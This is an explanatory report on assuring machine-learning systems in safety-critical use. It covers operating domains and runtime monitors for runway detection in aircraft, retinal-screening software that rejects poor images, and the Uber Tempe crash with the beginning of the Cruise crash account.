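For ordinary aircraft software, engineers start with what the aircraft must do, divide this into requirements for each system, and keep dividing until every piece of code serves a requirement and every requirement has a test. A trained network's weights can't be traced to requirements this way, because they are learned from example images and no weight corresponds to "find the runway from three nautical miles away".

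The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, acknowledged this problem in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) wrote that passing requirements down from level to level may not fully describe how a machine-learning system behaves, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and training.

The draft standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, keeps the existing standards where they still work. Engineers use the existing system standard to fit the network into the aircraft and the existing software standard to install the finished model. The draft adds a new process for the data between these two steps. As Cappi and colleagues interpret the draft, engineers have to trace in both directions between the operating domain and the data, to check that images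 cover every part of the domain and that no image falls outside it.

Cappi and colleagues published plots of LARD, a public set of runway images, in which the positions of the training images fill the whole approach path. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) later compared each image's position and orientation with the specified limits. They found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) were within those limits.

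### From the aircraft's domain to the network's

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers derive the model's operating domain from the aircraft's. They first list parameters for the environment (such as temperature, rain or image brightness), the aircraft's operation (altitude, speed, angles) and the system's health (such as whether a sensor has failed). Each parameter gets a range and, where it matters, a distribution. The engineers then allocate part of this domain to the subsystem, part of the subsystem's domain to the *ML constituent* (the model plus the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs), and finally a part to the model itself.

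One example is a function used during take-off. The constituent has to work at speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recordings from below sea level to train on, so the model's domain starts at sea level. A take-off from Amsterdam, whose airport lies about three metres below sea level, would fall into the gap. The constituent has to accept such an input but keep it away from the model, for instance by switching to a conventional function. If the engineers defined a single domain for both the constituent and the model, they could easily overlook this requirement.

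For landing, Cappi and colleagues define the domain mainly by six numbers.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the ground to the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Angle to the left or right of the centreline, seen from the aiming point | −4° to 4° |
| Angle of the descent path | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Yaw (direction of the nose relative to the runway) | −10° to 10° |
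| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

The network receives only pixels, so engineers must translate these ranges into properties of images. The camera's geometry determines where the runway can appear in the image and how large it can look. Weather becomes a range of brightness and contrast, with a distribution that may differ between airports such as Toulouse and Montreal. Other properties have no natural scale, and Cappi and colleagues sort these by how much a person would rely on them. The network should use the runway's shape and main markings, work without tyre marks, and ignore the colour of the surrounding fields.

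Engineers also have to narrow the operating domain when they find limits in the detector or the available images. An object detector cannot easily choose between parallel runways, so Cappi and colleagues restricted the domain to approaches where only one runway is a possible target. They also restricted it to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which they used to generate the images, could not produce bad weather or realistic nights. This second restriction was unrelated to the aircraft's operational needs, and adding images from Microsoft Flight Simulator later made it unnecessary.

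### In range but never seen

A list of ranges treats the parameters as independent, which they seldom are. In the take-off example, a speed of zero and an altitude of 15,000 feet are both in range, but they can't occur together because no runway is that high. Impossible combinations do little harm, but combinations that can occur and are missing from the training data are dangerous.

Suppose all the training images for a landing system come from approaches in calm air. Whenever the aircraft is 2° to 4° left of the centreline, its nose points 5° to 10° to the right, because the pilot is steering back. When it is right of the centreline by the same amount, its nose points 5° to 10° to the left. An aircraft then arrives in a strong wind from the left. It is 3° left of the centreline, and its nose points 8° to the left, into the wind. Both angles are well within the ranges seen in training, but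 no training image combines them. The runway is now 3 + 8 = 11° to the right of the middle of the picture, whereas in training it was always between 1° and 8° from the middle.

A monitor that checks each range separately accepts this input. Engineers could instead enclose the training data in a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every point. The hull would exclude the windy approach, but it would include an aircraft exactly on the centreline with its nose straight ahead, which lies halfway between the two groups and is also missing from the data.

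Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive a tighter boundary from the recordings themselves. They centre a bell-shaped function on every recorded point. At a distance of *d* widths from the point, its value is

a = exp(−d²/2).

They combine the values for all *N* points into one score,

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_N),

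and count an input as inside the domain if A reaches a threshold. In the landing example, let the width be 1° for the position and 2.5° for the direction of the nose. The windy approach is then about five widths from the nearest recording, which contributes 0.000004. Even a thousand recordings at that distance would give a score of only 0.004. The centred approach is 2.8 widths from its nearest neighbours, which contribute 0.018 each, so ten of them would give 0.17. In aviation tests by Christensen and colleagues, the threshold was about 0.99, and both approaches would fall well short of it.

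Those tests used data from a collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded states for its vertical part. In one test, the researchers removed a region from the data and measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from that region. The convex hull accepted 54.7% and the new method 4.2%. When the researchers also marked the region's points as forbidden, the new method's rate fell to 0.55%.

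The method also rejects many valid inputs. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold to exclude about 10% of inputs like the recorded ones. More than 99% of the test inputs it accepted were valid, but it accepted only 59% of the valid inputs for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. A landing system would have the same problem if it rejected a perfectly centred approach because none had been recorded. They also warn that the boundary shows where data are dense and does not measure safety. A dangerous condition that occurs in the recordings therefore stays inside the boundary.

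A boundary of this kind doesn't help if the engineers have left out a parameter that matters. Kaakai and colleagues call the resulting inputs *novelty*: they look normal on every listed parameter, but a complete description would have excluded them. The take-off domain, for example, includes altitude and Mach number but not temperature. The same airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warm air, so the model may respond as if the aircraft were slower. (The published figures, Mach 0.225 in place of 0.3 at 14,000 feet, exaggerate the effect, since they would require air at about 190 °C.) A monitor doesn't measure the missing parameter, so at best it may detect that the model's output is outside the normal range.

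### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues divide runtime monitors into three kinds and built a simple version of each for finding runways.

| Monitor | What it looks for | How it decides in the landing test |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Operation outside the specified conditions | Checks the aircraft's position and orientation against the six ranges |
| OOD monitor | Images unlike the training images | Measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme by the standards of the training data |
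| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor | Signs that the network is wrong | Compares the network's internal values for each detection with those from correct detections in training |

The ODD and OOD monitors can reject an image before the network runs. On an aircraft, the ODD monitor would get its data from satellite navigation and motion sensors. Engineers can verify it by ordinary methods because it applies fixed rules. The OMS monitor runs last. To prepare it, software groups the network's internal values from correct detections and draws a box around each group. In use, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

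Dario and colleagues use "OOD" more narrowly than most researchers do, only for monitors that use the input alone. Most of the scores described in the section on SMIRK, such as softmax confidence and energy, would therefore count as OMS because they come from the network itself.

They first removed the LARD images taken from outside the approach path. They trained a small detector related to SMIRK's on 6,410 of the remaining images, which showed 22 runways, and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Splitting by runway matters because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would put near-copies of training images in the validation set. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. A detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70% (the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover).

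The study sorts the test images by whether the network was right and whether the monitor rejected them. *Safety gain* is the share of all images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. *Residual hazard* is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. *Availability cost* is the share that the network got right but the monitor rejected. The last column of the next table is calculated by dividing the residual hazard by the share of images accepted.

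| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues argue that the three monitors complement one another because together they caught about half of the errors. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%, not far below the 9.7% the monitors achieved. Among the images the aircraft would use, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

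Only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance. Of the images it rejected, 38% were errors, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which has good reason to reject an image from outside the approach path even if the network gets it right, because the safety case does not cover it. (The published figures also don't quite fit together. The network found 78.1% of the runways, and since every image has exactly one, at least 21.9% of the images should count as errors.)

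### What each monitor misses

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. They left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. Three of the 15 results show how differently the other two monitors behave.

| Damage | Network wrong | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
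|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Severe random noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

The ODD monitor misses any condition it does not measure. Fog is outside the specified domain of clear daylight, but the data set has no weather information, so the monitor could check only the six ranges. It would also accept the windy approach from the earlier example.

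The OOD monitor rejected every image with severe noise and 95% of those with severe fog. The network got many of the foggy images right, but an aircraft approved only for clear daylight should reject them anyway. With medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as when they were undamaged, although the network's error rate had almost doubled. This kind of blur evidently leaves the four properties within their normal limits. The monitor would probably also accept a picture of a motorway that the network might mistake for a runway, since a motorway's brightness and edges can be normal. Because the monitor checks each property separately, it too can miss an unusual combination of normal values.

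The OMS monitor performed worst in the same conditions as the network. With severe noise, the network made errors on 82% of all images, but on only 36% of the images the monitor rejected. This is probably because the monitor examines detections, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway. Since there must be a runway ahead during an approach, the system could treat an empty result as a failure. With this rule, the monitor may be less dangerous in an aircraft than the figures suggest. A box in the wrong place is harder to deal with, because the later stages will calculate a position from it.

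Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. They kept the monitors simple to illustrate the three kinds, and better ones may well reject fewer good images. All their test images were synthetic, and Cappi and colleagues had left to future work the question of how well such images represent a real camera's, so these results don't show how often the monitors would reject images from a real approach.

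### EASA's guidance and the unfinished standard

EASA's main guidance is its Concept Paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from March 2024. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarises the requirements in certification guidance that apply during operation. The system must monitor the environmental conditions and check whether they match the distribution of the training data. Monitoring the conditions requires an ODD monitor. Checking them against the training distribution requires something closer to an OOD monitor, because a condition can be within the ODD and still be very rare in the training data.

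The analysis by Kaakai and colleagues, written as a foundation for ED-324, is more specific about handling unsuitable inputs. The constituent must keep inputs from outside the model's domain from reaching the model, either by filtering them out or by sending them to another function. The surrounding subsystem must do the same for inputs outside the constituent's domain. In a landing, the other function might be a conventional instrument landing system or the pilot, who can break off the approach.

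EASA's section on AI assurance also covers explaining a system's behaviour after operation, which is possible only if the aircraft has recorded what happened. For a rejected landing image, a useful record would contain the image, the aircraft's position and orientation, the network's output if the network ran, and the monitor that rejected the image. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

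Engineers can also use records of rejected inputs to find errors in the domain's definition. In the example by Kaakai and colleagues, the function would keep rejecting inputs from heavy cargo aircraft because they often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Engineers who studied those rejections would find either that the function was never meant for cargo aircraft or that the upper limit should have been Mach 0.5. If they raised the limit, they would also need training data for the higher speeds.

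None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA presents the Concept Paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, although it can refer to the paper in individual certification projects. On 3 June 2026 the agency published a proposed third issue, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

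EASA began the formal rulemaking by publishing a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. EASA's list of recent work for the September 2026 conference includes only the first proposal.

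The joint standard from SAE International in America and EUROCAE in Europe is late. The two standards bodies have had a joint committee since 2019, and EUROCAE opened a draft of ED-324 for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives its next meeting as 7 December 2026 and still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The accompanying reports, which contain supporting information and use cases, are due in June 2027, so even if the standard meets the December target, its first users will have to work without them for about six months.

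## Eye-screening software that refuses poor images

Software that screens for diabetic retinopathy can reject a poor image because a nurse can usually take another, whereas an aircraft on final approach has only seconds to respond when a monitor rejects an image. Diabetic retinopathy damages blood vessels in the retina, at the back of the eye, and can cause blindness if doctors don't treat it early. The software examines photographs of the retina and reports disease, no disease or "ungradable". The specification includes the "ungradable" output, and the safe response to it is to retake the photograph or refer the patient to an eye specialist.

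### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It requires four photographs, two of each eye. A quality algorithm checks their focus, colour and exposure, and whether they show the right part of the retina. A second algorithm checks for signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, only if the photographs pass. The quality check is a simple runtime monitor. If the photographs fail, it reports to the operator within seconds whether the problem is the image quality or the area shown.

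*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial on which the authorisation was partly based. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. If the software refused the pictures three times, the operator gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and could try three more times. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures with a different camera, and experts in Wisconsin graded these to provide the reference standard. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

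Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no complete reference grading, and the software refused the pictures of another 33 even after drops. Among the remaining 819, the software flagged 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (its *sensitivity*) and cleared 90.7% of the others (its *specificity*). It gave a result for 96.1% of the people with a complete reference grading. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, where the graders saw only the same pictures as the software.

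### Counting the refusals

The sensitivity and specificity leave out the 33 refused patients, of whom 10 had the disease and 23 did not. The effect of refusing them depends on what happens to them next. The table uses the raw counts, which give slightly different percentages from the published ones because those come from a statistical model.

| Treatment of refusals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
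|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Counted as failures | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
| Counted as referrals | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

Counting refusals as failures puts the sensitivity below the trial's goal of 85%. IDx-DR would still have passed the formal test, which was to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. (Abràmoff and colleagues also published a worst case of 80.7%, but that concerns the 40 people without a reference grading.)

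The last row is the most favourable to the software, since a specialist who examines a refused patient will probably find the disease. But it assumes that the patient goes to the specialist. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, which is why they are screened at their family doctor's.

If *S* is the sensitivity on accepted pictures and *u* is the share of people with the disease whom the software refuses, the sensitivity with refusals as failures is

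S_all = S · (1 − u).

In the trial, *u* was 10/208, or about 5%, so the loss was small. If the same software refused a fifth of the people with the disease, S_all would drop to 70%, but the published sensitivity would still be 87.4%.

Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. The trial left out 73 people because of refusals or missing reference gradings. Of these, 48% had a clouded lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the people left out and 28% of those analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but in a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a thousand trials. Missing reference gradings may explain the difference as well as refusals, so a reviewer would need separate figures for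 the two groups.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google tested its eye-screening software in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for a reading. The software could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that busy clinics could not always take pictures that met the software's threshold for image quality.

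The eye-screening software refused more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a certain standard. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow internet connections also caused delays, because the software ran on remote servers. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

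When the software refused a picture, clinics told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a refused picture, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. Editing worries me more for safety than for the time it wastes, because brightening a picture until it passes can get around the check without recovering missing detail.

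The referrals would also have overwhelmed the specialists. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million people. If the software refused images from a fifth of them and clinics referred all of that fifth, each of the 200 specialists would get 2,700 extra appointments a year, about 11 per working day.

Google changed the study's procedure in response. Eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's records, and clinics stopped referring these patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a needless journey, though they again had to wait for a specialist to read their images.

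*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the same programme with 7,651 patients at nine sites. The software found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who re-read every image as a safeguard found 84.8%. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients, whether for disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. In a comment on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) objected that better attendance and savings in specialists' time were "implied but unproven", and that the health system might have nobody to treat the patients it referred.

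### Field evidence from 2025 and 2026

These early studies describe software and clinics from 2017 to 2020, and use has grown a great deal since. The manufacturer of IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, reports more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), and Google Research reports over one million screenings. Refusals remain common. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of deployed systems, found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable.

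The largest of the newer studies comes from southern India, where Google's software had screened more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues had American ophthalmologists grade a random sample of 4,537 images. The software refused 947 of them (20.9%) and the ophthalmologists refused 596 (13.1%), so the ophthalmologists could read at least 351 of the images that the software refused. The software refused 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people.

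On gradable images, the software's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%. It graded four severe cases as moderate, which at that sensitivity implies a total of about 133 severe cases. The ophthalmologists had found 146, so the software apparently rejected about 13 as ungradable. Counting those as misses would lower the sensitivity to about 88%. Brant and colleagues report that the software missed no severe case, because the clinics referred everyone with a moderate grade or an ungradable eye. Both descriptions are correct, but the second depends on patients keeping their appointments.

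*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse figures from a study of 875 patients at a German hospital. Staff could not get pictures of 10.5% of the patients, the software refused the images of another 26.1%, and only 63.4% received a result. The software's grade matched the ophthalmologist's exactly in 54.2% of patients with a result, or 34.2% when patients without a result were counted as failures. Most mismatches were overestimates.

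Procedure probably explains much of the difference from the American trial's 96.1%. The German study allowed no eye drops and no retakes after a refusal. In the American trial, the software accepted images from 64.7% of participants on the first attempt, almost the same share as in Germany, and retakes and drops raised this to 96.1%. The German hospital also included children and people who had already had laser treatment. Some of these patients were outside the input space in the American specification, because the FDA had authorised IDx-DR for adults of 22 or older with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

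Hunfeld and colleagues also found that people without a full set of pictures were often those who most needed a diagnosis. Staff could not get a full set for 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. Small pupils and cataracts, both more common with age, caused many of the other failures. So *u*, the share of people with the disease who get no result, can be well above the overall refusal rate.

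Practice reduces refusals. The software refused 46.9% of one medical student's patients on the first day and none on the fourth, though the rate rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. In an American study reported by The Hospitalist, medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, and 42.5% were ungradable. Screening worked better in eye clinics, where a trained photographer took the photographs.

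A low refusal rate can mean that the software is accepting images it should refuse. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), another Indian study, the software accepted 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts, and the software refused only four of those 50. It also found only 26.5% of cases of swelling in the central retina, although poor images may not be the reason.

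IDx-DR can't assess a person who has only one eye, however sharp the photographs are. It requires two images of each eye, so the data format puts this patient outside its input space. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) contrasts it with RetCAD, a competing product that accepts between one and eight images per eye.

Buyers often can't compare how products handle poor images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review in which about 31 studies left ungradable images out of their results.

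### What reaches the manufacturer and the FDA

A clinic that notices a problem can complain to the manufacturer, which must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Doctors and patients can also report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

This system is poorly suited to errors in screening. When the software misses a disease, the patient goes home with a reassuring result, and if a doctor finds the disease two years later, perhaps no one will connect it with the earlier test. Refusing an image is a permitted output, so a clinic could send away 40% of its patients without a result and the software would not appear to have malfunctioned.

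The reports that do arrive are often incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices and found extensive gaps in four key fields. It counted "not applicable" as a completed entry, so the share of useful entries may be even lower. The reports are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that device classifications have no codes specific to AI, so the researchers had to sort reports by hand. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), researchers searched by manufacturer and product name. The main category for software problems covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, so it can include both a frozen screen and a network's wrong answer.

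A small number of reports is therefore very weak evidence that a device works well. Regular sampling, as in the Indian study, is much better because it includes errors that nobody noticed, but it needs large samples. The programme drew about 400 images each quarter, which would include about 13 severe cases at the rate in the study. If the sensitivity fell from 97% to 87%, a quarterly sample would show at most one miss about half the time (0.87^13 + 13 × 0.13 × 0.87^12 ≈ 0.48). Developers would have to combine several quarters or deliberately sample more images from people with severe disease.

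### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer that finds a weakness may want to retrain the software. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews and approves together with the device. The manufacturer can then release each planned change without a new submission, whereas under ISO/PAS 8800, each modified system should be re-approved.

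FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version. It recommends that a plan have three parts. The last column of the table gives an invented example for software that refuses too many older patients.

| Part of the plan | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain the quality check on pictures from people with small pupils or cataracts |
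| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release them | Use new test patients, half of them over 60; release only if refusals fall and sensitivity on accepted pictures stays at 85% or more |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Fewer needless referrals, but some accepted pictures may hide disease; specialists re-read a sample of them |

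The test in the second row needs both conditions because a manufacturer could easily reduce refusals by lowering the quality threshold. The diagnostic algorithm would then be working on worse pictures, so the earlier evidence on accuracy would no longer apply. Brant and colleagues mention that each institution could in principle have its own threshold. That would be useful where specialists are scarce, but each setting would need its own test results.

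Plans can cover both manual updates by engineers and automatic updates by software. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive, so the manufacturer of IDx-DR could not use a plan to extend it to children. If a new version fails the tests in the protocol, the plan does not authorise its release. The FDA says the law also lets it set performance requirements and require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA has already authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market.

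A plan can include only changes that somebody thought of before the FDA reviewed it. A manufacturer might well foresee cataracts, which doctors know to be a problem, but not that nurses would edit refused pictures. If an unforeseen weakness needs new software, the manufacturer generally has to go back to the FDA. It can sometimes avoid this by improving how clinics take the pictures, since a darker room, eye drops and a practised operator all reduce refusals.

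## The Uber and Cruise crashes of 2018 and 2023

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just thrown into its lane, then dragged her about 20 feet. Investigators of both crashes published what the software was computing at intervals of a fraction of a second. Uber's engineers had left a common situation out of their specification. Cruise's engineers worked out within hours what their car had done, but the company's first two written reports to the federal regulator omitted the dragging.

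### Changing labels in Tempe

In the 2018 crash, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crossing. It was almost 10 p.m., and the road was dry and had street lights. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States but does not assign blame, published a timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the timeline, the car was driving itself at 44 mph in the right-hand lane, with one operator behind the wheel, when its radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact.

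The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It detected the woman early enough but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
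| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle, the goal was usually to follow its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Calculating a speed requires at least two positions, so the software usually treated a relabelled object as stationary at first. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that the object was driving or cycling along its lane. Its predictions for the woman therefore alternated between staying still and following a lane, when she was actually walking towards the car's path.

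The wrong labels were an error in perception, the part of the system that relies most on machine learning. The NTSB calls identifying objects a challenging task for any automated driving system, and a person walking beside a bicycle has features of two of Uber's classes. Discarding the positions was a separate design decision, and it probably contributed more to the crash. The system could have used them to detect that the object was moving sideways into the car's lane without classifying it as a cyclist or a pedestrian.

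The specification had another gap. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no goal at all, because the designers had made no allowance for people who cross in the middle of a block. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it went on labelling the person a pedestrian. In the terms of ISO 21448, the missing goal was an insufficiency of specification. (In one passage NTSB gives it as the reason why the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. That does not fit its own description of the design, in which people away from crossings could have the label but not the goal.)

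The crash happened inside the car's ODD. Uber allowed tests on city and country roads at up to 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but not darkness. The company also knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. It taught its operators to watch for them and rehearsed this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told the NTSB that they met such pedestrians routinely. The designers of the path prediction had nevertheless left this case out. A record of known insufficiencies, of the kind that ISO/PAS 8800 now calls for, could have given the trainers and the designers the same information.

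### Delayed braking and a distracted operator

The software recognised an emergency, which it defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator when this second began. If the danger remained, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

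Removing the one-second delay alone would not have helped much. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would still have led to an impact at 30 to 35 mph, because the braking force could build up only slowly. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

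The failure to predict her path mattered more. When the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was about 50 metres away, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even under the gentle braking limits. The sensors had been detecting her for three seconds by then.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's system was meant to handle pedestrians only up to 43 mph, slightly slower than the car was travelling. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, is better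 evidence. The same model of car, driven at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

That left the operator, who had a television programme streaming on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. Over the trip, she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react.

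The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber's part arguably deserves more weight, because its design made one person the only effective safeguard. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It rarely checked video from the operator-facing cameras, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching for an automated system's failures, and get worse as failures become rarer.

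Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere, and braked in an emergency even if braking could only soften the impact. Volvo's emergency braking system stayed enabled. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed this failure, but not that it had fixed others. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking, though it had tested this only at the new, lower speed.

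### How the Cruise car came to drag a pedestrian

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators after the San Francisco crash, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The redactions cover much of the section on how the car chose its response to a collision, so outsiders cannot check how Cruise had justified the rules for that choice.

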